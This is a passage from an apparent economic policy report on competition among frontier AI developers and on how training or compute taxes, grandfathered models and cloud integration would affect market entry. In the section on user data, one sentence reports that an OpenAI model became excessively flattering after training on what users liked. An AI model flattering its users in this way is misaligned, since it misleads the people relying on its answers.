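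They add that doubling an AI model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. In the economic model above, this means a high β. If doubling quality took 1,000 times as much training, β would be about 10 and there would be room for almost seven firms. If it took only ten times as much, there would be room for three. But u measures what customers will pay for, which may differ from the performance researchers measure. An AI model that makes slightly fewer mistakes may be worth far more to a company that wants to leave it working unsupervised.

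*Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* describes a simpler model, by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which the number of firms depends on how strongly customers respond to spending. A firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets 2^γ times as many customers. If γ is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market grows. If γ is between 1 and 2, the number approaches γ/(γ − 1), which is six firms when γ is 1.2 and three when it is 1.5. Schmalensee's model was about advertising, but the two sides on AI also disagree about how strongly customers respond to spending. Many developers can survive if most customers are content with a free model that is six months old, which would make γ low, but only a few can if customers pay heavily for the best model available, which would make γ high.

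Korinek and Vipra argue that imitation could become harder, partly because competition has made laboratories secretive. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, most published their research on model design fairly freely. Newcomers now have to work more out for themselves or pay a premium to hire people who already know. The premium arises because the best researchers prefer companies with plenty of computing power and talented colleagues.

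Cheap imitation also changes which taxes are harmful. A 30 percent levy on a $5 million training run is $1.5 million, which would hardly stop anyone, but the $50 million licence from the previous section would cost ten times as much as the run itself.

Even if only four companies stay at the frontier, Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to the best number. The leaders earn high profits for a few months, which rewards them for innovating, and then imitators take those profits away, which forces the leaders to innovate again. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast could use the same argument to oppose so much competition. Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to concerns about existential risk, but they treat that risk as separate from market power.

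### Do users make a leading company stronger?

A company with more users collects more data, which could improve its model and attract still more users. This feedback helped make some digital platforms dominant. Korinek and Vipra say it could also tip the AI market toward a dominant company, but they concede that user data isn't the main source of improvement in AI. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that if the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly enough as a company collects more, extra data can help the companies that are behind more than the leader.

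Goldstein and Salib go further, noting that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A developer needs good problems and a way to check the answers, and it can create both without customers. Training too much on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became excessively flattering. They allow that user data could matter again if models have to learn from practical work, such as guiding an electrician through a repair. On the evidence so far, data feedback is a weak reason to expect a monopoly.

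User habit is a stronger barrier to entry. Korinek and Vipra argue that inertia makes it much harder to win customers away from a dominant company, and that flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from paying for several services at once. In November 2024, people comparing answers from the two highest-ranked models would be expected to prefer the leader's only about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI still had far more users than its competitors, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its entering the market first.

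Goldstein and Salib answer that customers have different tastes. Some prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or use one for code and the other for mathematics, and they may go on paying for both. This would let more companies survive than in the model above, where everyone agrees on what is best. They also point to falling prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model at its release in April 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. A company whose customers couldn't leave would have had little reason to cut its price so sharply. Still, these are prices for software developers, so they are weak evidence of how readily people who use a chatbot out of habit would switch.

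Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop," in which a laboratory with better models than its rivals can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model faster. If progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly, its lead could keep growing until nobody else can compete. Goldstein and Salib's arguments about training costs and user data don't apply to this advantage, because it comes from the model itself. Imitation would limit it only if followers could copy new methods faster than the leader found them, or could use the leader's best models in their own research. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring companies to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools, though they warn that sharing very capable models could be dangerous.

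## Have rising training costs kept new developers out since 2023?

The most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. New developers have still entered the market, but most have stayed some months behind the leaders, and several have sold their businesses or stopped training large models. A training levy would add to these costs, so it matters whether cost held them back.

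### The price of one run and the price of a laboratory

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both figures cover electricity and wear on the chips. Estimates that use cloud rental prices for the chips instead are about twice as high on average. Goldstein and Salib's figure for GPT-4 is higher still, at more than $100 million, probably because it includes more than the final run.

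| Model | Released | Estimated cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Just over $5 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A few tens of millions |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About $200 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million |

The Claude figure comes from Anthropic's own comments, which Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 in two ways, by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price and by adding up depreciation and power costs, and got $490 million both times.

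Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across 45 frontier models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about twofold a year. The true record may be higher, because the estimates cover only some models.

Training costs haven't risen with every release. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to improve a model's reasoning after pre-training, the stage in which it learns from vast amounts of text. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computing. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

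Final training runs also take up a small part of a laboratory's computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about 10 percent of it on final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 spent far less. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million, 23 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai $216 million, 12 percent of it on final runs.

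Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of that pays for serving customers rather than training models. Epoch also estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, though a developer that rents its computing avoids that bill. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year.

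### Who entered, and who reached the frontier

The table lists the main newcomers and two large companies that tried to catch up. A competitive model here is one that scored close to the leading models of its day on common tests.

| Developer | Started | Early money | First competitive model | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | $12 billion in two rounds in 2024 | Grok 3, after about two years | Its own data centre in Memphis |
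| DeepSeek | 2023 | An undisclosed sum from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | R1, after about 18 months | Its own chips and High-Flyer's |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Over $1 billion in early 2024, led by Alibaba | Kimi K2, after a little over two years | Mostly rented |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | About $530 million in 2023 | Mistral Large, after ten months | Rented |
| Amazon | Nova models, 2024 | Amazon's own revenue | Nova, competitive mainly on price | Its own cloud |
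| Meta | Relaunch in June 2025 | Meta's own revenue, including $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI | Muse Spark, after ten months | Its own data centres |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $3 billion by April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | Rented from Google |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | Rented |

Former OpenAI leaders Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, respectively. Thinking Machines entered the market without a frontier model of its own. Its first product was a tool for adapting other developers' open models.

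Many companies can build a good model, but far fewer can match the best one. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's paper, reports that 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024, 19 months after its release. The newsletter Interconnects described a crowded field of open-weight developers in 2025 but only four substantive providers of closed models.

xAI is the clearest case of a new company reaching the frontier. Its Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Even so, xAI probably had the least computing of the five leading laboratories in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, behind OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. It had also raised far more money than most start-ups can.

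### Who left

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI, and Character.AI began relying more on other developers' models.

Adept raised $350 million in March 2023, and Amazon hired its founders and part of its team in June 2024. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting significant attention to raising money for its models. This statement is the most direct evidence that training costs pushed a developer out. Inflection's departure suggests a different problem, since it had trained a good model but had few paying customers.

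SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. xAI lost its independence but kept training frontier models, so the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most of the newcomers release open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair measure of how far they trail. The average lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

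The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months on the institute's own cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth. None of these comparisons includes models that the leading laboratories keep for their own use.

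The followers have stayed within months of the frontier even as frontier training runs became more expensive, which suggests that cost alone isn't holding them back. The lag was smallest, though, around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

That lag of a few months comes with a large difference in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This fits the view that customers pay heavily for the best model, but Chinese developers also charge less and give many models away, which could explain some of the difference.

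Market shares among the leading developers can still change quickly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models at 12 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in November 2025. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. But data from Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, also show Anthropic gaining on its rivals. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers on Ramp's measure in April 2026.

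### What made entry possible

A given level of AI ability gets cheaper every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year, and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, put the factor at thirteen. These are mainly prices for using models, so they overstate how fast training gets cheaper. Epoch's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months is a better guide for an entrant. A percentage levy would raise that cost but wouldn't stop it from falling.

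Followers also save money by learning from leaders. According to Denain and Wu, followers can skip many costly experiments by reading published research, studying how a rival's model behaves, or training on its answers. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI did, which is consistent with skipping experiments. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

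Hiring can give a developer know-how that buying chips doesn't. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller rival models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect xAI lacked other labs' improved methods. Meta's relaunch in 2025 relied heavily on hiring researchers from competitors.

A training levy wouldn't make published research or new staff more expensive. If it covered experiments as well as final training runs, it would even favour followers, who run fewer experiments. A 10 percent levy would have cost OpenAI $500 million on its research computing in 2024 and MiniMax $14 million on its spending for the year.

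The levy would directly raise the cost of computing, whether a developer rents or owns it. MiniMax rents all of its research computing, and Z.ai rents most of it. Plenty has been available to rent, since the five leading laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. INET, however, argues that early leaders have locked up scarce computing, data and researchers.

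Entrants also needed backers who would wait for a return. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, Elon Musk and his investors financed xAI, and Amazon and Meta used money from their existing businesses. A levy would increase the amount of such funding that entrants need.

### When would a 10 percent levy be decisive?

A 10 percent levy on a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost $49 million. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). The levy would take less than a thousandth of that, but a larger share of what most entrants raised.

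| Developer | Money raised | Levy as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | 0.08 percent |
| xAI, 2024 | $12 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Safe Superintelligence, to April 2025 | $3 billion | 1.6 percent |
| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | $2 billion | 2.5 percent |
| Moonshot, early 2024 | $1 billion | 4.9 percent |
| Mistral, 2023 | $530 million | 9.2 percent |

The levy stops an entrant only if the entrant can afford the training run but not the run plus the levy, which means a budget between $490 million and $539 million. Mistral's early funding would have given it a training budget in that range only if it had spent all of the money on one run and nothing on staff or experiments.

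A more realistic budget includes experiments. If the final run is 10 percent of research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole programme costs $4.9 billion, or $5.4 billion with a levy on all of it. xAI could have paid either amount, but Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Moonshot and Mistral could not have paid even the lower one. At MiniMax's ratio of 23 percent, the programme costs about $2.2 billion without the levy and about $2.4 billion with it, and no company in the table could have paid the first amount but not the second.

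An entrant that could afford the whole programme might still stay out if the $490 million levy was more than the profit it expected.

The levy would mostly delay followers with a fixed budget. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, it takes 8 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.1 months, to fall enough to offset a 10 percent levy. A 30 percent levy would take three months to offset, compared with the four-month gap that Epoch found between the best open and closed models in early 2026. The gap would grow by less than the delay if the leaders also paid the levy and trained smaller models as a result.

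### Would a tax have stopped the recent entrants?

A tenfold rise in training costs didn't stop new developers from entering, but the possible reward grew too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure expense was not quite four times as high. Growth like that persuades investors to fund more expensive training. A 10 percent tax would raise the cost without increasing the reward, so the continued entry of new developers doesn't show that the tax would be harmless.

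The list of entrants also leaves out would-be developers who were deterred by the cost. The four start-ups on the list that produced a competitive model were all founded in 2023, when the most expensive training run cost about $40 million. The two younger start-ups had more early funding than Mistral but hadn't released a competitive model by the end of 2025. That may reflect strategy more than cost, since Safe Superintelligence said from the start that it didn't plan to sell products before it had built superintelligence.

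Amazon and Meta could afford very large training runs and still fell behind, so the small number of developers at the frontier doesn't show that cost is the main barrier, either. When a developer lacks know-how rather than money, a tax on computing makes little difference to whether it catches up.

At least one incumbent can now pay a tax more easily than Ramzanali's observation about unprofitable laboratories suggests. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and holds $131 billion. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. A start-up that owed the same percentage would have to persuade investors to cover it.

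DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese, and a US levy wouldn't apply to models they train in China. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how American start-ups would fare if they had to pay the levy while competing with untaxed rivals.

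## What if models trained before the tax are exempt?

Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new tax or rule. A training levy exempts finished models automatically unless the law provides otherwise.

Suppose a company finishes a $1 billion model the day before a 20 percent training levy begins. A rival that wants to match it must now spend $1 billion on training and $200 million on the levy. The exemption gives the first company a $200 million cost advantage, so that company can raise its prices up to the point where a rival would expect to earn back the full $1.2 billion.

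An exempt model's advantage shrinks as the model ages. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, the tax on a matching model after t months is $200 million × 2^(−t/8).

| Age of the exempt model | Cost of matching it | Levy the rival owes |
|---|---|---|
| New | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 8 months | $500 million | $100 million |
| 16 months | $250 million | $50 million |
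| 24 months | $125 million | $25 million |

The owner loses whatever is left when it trains a replacement from scratch and pays the levy itself.

### Why exempt power plants stayed open

The closest precedent is the US Clean Air Act. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process that in effect forced large new coal boilers to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them. Lawmakers expected these boilers to close after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call the exemption a "tragic flaw" in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The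 Regulatory Review, 2016).

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviewed research on rules that are stricter for newer equipment. Owners keep a machine until maintaining it costs more than it earns. Nobody would build new machines unless the price of their output covered their cost, so a rule that makes new machines more expensive raises that price. Owners of old machines receive the higher price without bearing the new cost, so it pays to maintain those machines for longer.

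For example, suppose there is no interest and a boiler's yearly maintenance cost starts at zero and rises by $1 million each year. A boiler that earns $R million a year before maintenance will run for R years and earn $R²/2 million after maintenance over its life. If a boiler costs $450 million to build, competition brings R to 30, because 30²/2 = 450. If scrubbers raise the cost of a new boiler to $648 million, R rises to 36, and an old boiler runs for 36 years instead of 30.

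Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues measured the exemption's real effect in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (2025), the published version of the 2022 working paper. The working paper's data cover 1,238 coal boilers at 429 power plants between 1985 and 2017. The researchers compared exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review, adjusting for differences such as age, size, state sulphur rules and the price of pollution permits. In the published results, the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

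Exempt boilers were older by definition, so they were not fully comparable to non-exempt ones. Bialek and colleagues argue that this age difference probably makes the estimated effect on survival too small, because newer boilers were more efficient and would have outlasted the older ones by more if both had faced the same rules.

### Do AI models become outdated too quickly for this to matter?

Grandfathering did less lasting damage with cars, which wear out faster than power plants. Stavins describes a study by Gruenspecht of the 1981 emissions standards for new American cars. The standards made new cars more expensive and cut sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, so people kept driving old ones. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but 4.5 percent lower by 1990.

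AI models are replaced much faster than cars. In the boiler example, a machine's life grows with the square root of the cost of a new one, so a 20 percent levy would lengthen it by about 9.5 percent, or almost three years for a boiler that would have run for 30. If a model's earnings fall steadily as better ones appear, the same levy would add about five weeks to the life of a model that its owner would have replaced after a year.

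Those five weeks might even make people safer. Old boilers were dirtier than new ones, but old AI models are usually less capable than new ones, and capability is a large part of the danger a corrective tax targets. However, an old model may lack newer safeguards against misuse.

Old models also differ from old boilers in that developers can build on them, which could prolong the exemption. A developer can train an old model further, use it to generate training data, or distil it, which means training another model to imitate its answers.

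Suppose the owner of the exempt $1 billion model immediately spends $100 million on improving it. If the tax covers further training, the owner pays $20 million in tax. A newcomer that starts from scratch and spends $1.1 billion to reach the same level pays $220 million, so the owner keeps its $200 million advantage in the improved model. If the owner waits 16 months, the newcomer can recreate the original model for $250 million, and the advantage falls to $50 million. The owner can therefore keep the advantage when it improves the model, but the advantage still shrinks as the original becomes cheaper to recreate. If the tax didn't cover further training, each round of improvement would add to the advantage.

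If the exemption applies to the model rather than its first owner, newcomers can download an exempt open-weight model and improve it. This limits the advantage of companies that keep their models closed, although the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by several months.

### The EU's rule for older models

The EU's AI Act gives developers extra time to meet new obligations for older models. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A company that put a model on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of newer models since August 2026.

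The EU's amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* keeps the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models. It also gives providers until 2 December 2026 to meet a transparency requirement for systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August 2026.

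The extra time depends on when a company released a model, so a company that had trained a model but not released it got no extra time for it. A tax with the same cutoff would reward companies for releasing models early, perhaps before they finished testing them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count a model as the same one from its main pre-training run through any later development by the same company. The extra time covers all of that development, so a company could keep improving a model it released in July 2025 without losing the 2027 deadline. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

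Other companies face a stricter test. A company that modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the computing originally used to train it becomes the provider of a new model, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits its documentation duties to the changes it made. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this limit never applies to the original developer. A tax that copied both rules would let an established company improve its own model untaxed while taxing a newcomer for the same work.

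The guidelines do make one concession to newcomers. The European Commission promises particular consideration for companies that expect difficulty complying and hadn't released a model in the highest-risk class before August 2025.

### What counts as new training?

A training levy needs its own definition, and each of the obvious ones gives developers a way to pay less.

| What the levy covers | How a developer could respond |
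|---|---|
| Only new pre-training runs | Put more computing into further training of exempt models |
| Further training above a third of the original computing | Stop just below the limit, or divide the work into smaller rounds |
| A model's whole training history, once anyone trains it further | Leave exempt models unimproved |
| All computing used for training after the start date | Use exempt models to produce training data, if the levy doesn't cover that |

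A limit of one third favours whoever owns the largest exempt model. The owner of a $1 billion model could spend $333 million on further training without paying the tax, but the owner of a $5 million model could spend less than $1.7 million.

Taxing a model's whole history would discourage improvements, including those that make it safer. A $10 million update to the exempt $1 billion model would create a tax bill of $202 million. Owners of old power plants faced a similar problem, because a major modification could end a plant's exemption. Stavins argues that this discouraged them from making the plants more efficient. Bushnell and Wolfram's *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found that stricter enforcement reduced investment at plants at risk of losing their exemption but had no discernible effect on emissions.

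Lawmakers could exempt safety training, but developers often use the same methods to make a model safer and to make it more useful. The exemption would give them a reason to label as much of their training as possible "safety training."

A levy on all training computing after the start date has the fewest gaps, especially if it includes the computing used to generate data. It would need to apply only above a minimum amount of computing, to spare companies that make small changes to other developers' models. It would also need to count more kinds of computing than the EU's rules do. When the European Commission decides whether a model is large enough to fall into the highest-risk class, it counts the computing used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. It doesn't count the computing used to generate publicly accessible data, or to train a model that another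 model imitates. If the tax followed the same rules, a developer could publish its generated data to reduce its tax, or distil an exempt model without paying tax on the original training.

The Commission also accepts estimates of computing within 30 percent of the true amount. That may be accurate enough for sorting models into classes, but a 30 percent error on a $200 million levy is $60 million.

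### The case for exempting old models

A tax can't make past training smaller or safer, so Faivre and Cen's principle that a corrective tax should fall on something the taxpayer can still reduce supports an exemption. Companies also chose those training runs under the old rules. If governments tax past decisions, investors may demand higher returns in case it happens again, which would hurt newcomers most because they depend on outside money.

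Stavins finds similar arguments for exempting existing power plants reasonable. It can seem unfair to change the rules for plants already built, and putting pollution controls in a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one. But companies that build new plants may find it unfair that their competitors are exempt, and the cost argument doesn't account for the reason an exemption gives owners to keep old plants running.

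The case for exemption is also weaker for risks that continue after training. A criminal could still steal or misuse a model trained before the tax, and its owner can reduce that risk by guarding it better, restricting access or deleting it.

### How could a law limit the advantage?

Lawmakers could end the exemption on a set date. The EU's two-year transition would be too long, because at Epoch's rate seven-eighths of the advantage would disappear before the exemption ended. After six months, the advantage in the $1 billion example would still be about $119 million. If the owner then owed 20 percent of the model's original cost, or $200 million, it might withdraw the model instead of paying. A levy based on the current cost of matching the model would be closer to what a rival pays.

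A recurring charge on every model in use would make the training date irrelevant. The token tax in H.R. 10044 comes close, because it applies to the tokens a company's models process, regardless of the models' age. For power plants, Stavins suggests capping total pollution and issuing tradable permits, so that old and new plants pay the same price per tonne emitted. A charge on AI models in use would give owners a reason to retire risky old ones, but it would miss models that a laboratory keeps but doesn't use, and nobody could collect it on every downloaded copy of an open model.

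A one-off levy on existing models would take away their owners' windfall without making entry cheaper. In the earlier Cournot example, charging the three incumbents the same 225 as the newcomer would remove their extra earnings, but the newcomer would still stay out because its costs wouldn't change. S. 4825 is also a levy on existing companies, but it would take half of each covered company's shares regardless of which models the company owns.

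If lawmakers announce a levy months in advance, developers can rush to train before it begins. At Epoch's rate of progress, reaching the same level of ability a month earlier costs about 9 percent more. Avoiding a 20 percent levy would therefore justify bringing a run forward by up to 8 × log₂(1.2), or 2.1 months, and avoiding a 50 percent levy by up to 4.7 months. Developers might move even earlier if doing so increased sales, or if they could train an unusually large model before the deadline and build on it untaxed afterwards. Companies with their own data centres could move most easily, while a newcomer would have to rent chips when demand was high.

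Bialek and colleagues think a rush to build coal boilers was unlikely, because the cutoff came close to the announcement of the rules and boilers take a long time to plan and build. They lacked the construction dates to check this. Training a model takes only months, so a long notice period would be more likely to cause a rush in AI. A tax that applied from the day it was announced would prevent the rush, and it could spare work already done by covering only computing used after that day. But if the legislature then took a year to pass it, developers would spend that year not knowing whether they owed the tax.

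## Who pays a compute tax when cloud companies also build AI?

Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a compute tax would usually reach them through the rent. The largest cloud companies also train their own models. Korinek and Vipra list this vertical integration, in which one company works at several stages of production, as one of two main concerns about competition in AI. A compute tax could favour these companies, depending on how much of the tax they add to the rent and how the law treats the chips they use themselves.

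### Who rents from whom

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes three partnerships. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers had to spend a large part of this money on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". The developers also got discounted computing, to varying degrees. The cloud companies got rights to some of the revenue, as well as technical and financial information that could help them build competing models. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change clouds, and could affect whether cloud companies limit the computing available to everyone else.

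These ties have since grown larger and less exclusive. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains a major shareholder, and OpenAI will keep paying it 20 percent of revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of the total. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI has added $100 billion to its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

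Amazon had also put $18 billion into Anthropic by June 2026, and Google can buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when they go on sale to the public (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and it owes this money whether or not it uses the computing (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026).

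Google is the most integrated of these companies, since it designs chips, runs a cloud and trains the Gemini models. It plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic under contracts worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

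Forlini also describes Anthropic's plan to set up its own data centres, but Anthropic will lease the computing in those too. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. Even a leading developer can therefore lease almost all of its computing.

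### How much of the tax reaches the renter?

In a competitive market, the share of a tax that owners pass on to renters depends on how strongly each side responds to price. The elasticity of supply, ε_S, is the percentage by which owners increase the computing they offer when the rent rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, ε_D, is the percentage by which renters cut their use after the same increase.

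Suppose a small tax equal to t percent of the rent increases what renters pay by r percent. Renters cut their use by ε_D × r percent. Owners receive t − r percent less, so they cut supply by ε_S × (t − r) percent. The two cuts must match, which gives

pass-through = r/t = ε_S/(ε_S + ε_D).

If the number of chips is fixed, the supply elasticity ε_S is zero and the owner bears the whole tax, because charging more would leave chips idle. If owners can easily expand or delay new data centres, ε_S is large and renters bear nearly all of the tax. With ε_S = 3 and a demand elasticity ε_D = 1, a tax of $1 per chip-hour raises the rent by 75 cents. The burden should therefore move from owners to renters over several years, as owners build less than they would have without the tax.

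A tax on training alone would reach renters sooner, because owners can switch chips to answering customers' queries. Suppose training uses 40 percent of a fixed stock of chips and queries use 60 percent, and both kinds of demand have an elasticity of 1. The supply of chips to training then has an elasticity of 60/40, or 1.5. Developers would pay 60 cents of each $1 of tax on training. The pre-tax rent on every chip would fall by the other 40 cents, which would make it cheaper to run existing models.

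Cloud companies with market power pass on a different share of the tax. Suppose one cloud sells computing at a price of 100 − Q, where Q is the quantity it sells, and each unit costs it 20. It earns most by charging 60. A tax of 20 per unit raises its cost to 40 and its best price to 70, so it passes on 10, or half the tax. With N identical clouds competing as in the earlier Cournot example, the share passed on is N/(N + 1), or 75 percent for three clouds. These results depend on linear demand. If demand had a constant elasticity of 3, a monopoly would raise its price by $1.50 for each $1 of tax.

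Long contracts can override all of this for years. If Anthropic's contracts let its suppliers add new taxes to the bill, Anthropic would bear almost the whole tax, because it couldn't avoid the tax by using fewer chips. If the contracts fix the total price, the suppliers would bear it. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic would therefore struggle to pass on the tax unless its competitors' costs rose too.

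### Two developers with the same hardware

Suppose an independent developer rents computing for $1 billion, of which $400 million is the cloud company's margin. An integrated competitor uses the same hardware, which costs it $600 million. If a 10 percent tax applies to the invoice for rented computing and to cost for a company's own use, the independent developer owes $100 million and the integrated company owes $60 million.

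Now suppose each developer uses 250 million chip-hours. A tax of 32 cents per chip-hour would cost each of them $80 million and raise the same $160 million in total.

| | Independent developer | Integrated developer | Gap in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $1,000 million | $600 million | $400 million |
| 10 percent of the invoice | $1,100 million | $660 million | $440 million |
| 32 cents per chip-hour | $1,080 million | $680 million | $400 million |

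The $400 million gap overstates the integrated company's natural advantage. If the company could have rented those chips to someone else for $1 billion, it gives up that income by using them itself. The extra $40 million, by contrast, comes from the law, which taxes one company's margin and not the other's.

The invoice tax might harm the independent developer less than these figures suggest, because a $400 million margin may be a sign of market power, and a powerful cloud company may not pass on the full tax. If it passed on half, the developer would pay about $50 million more, which is less than the integrated competitor's $60 million. The margin in the example is invented, and real margins are hard to find. Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 without disclosing its profit on it.

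### Taxes that reward integration

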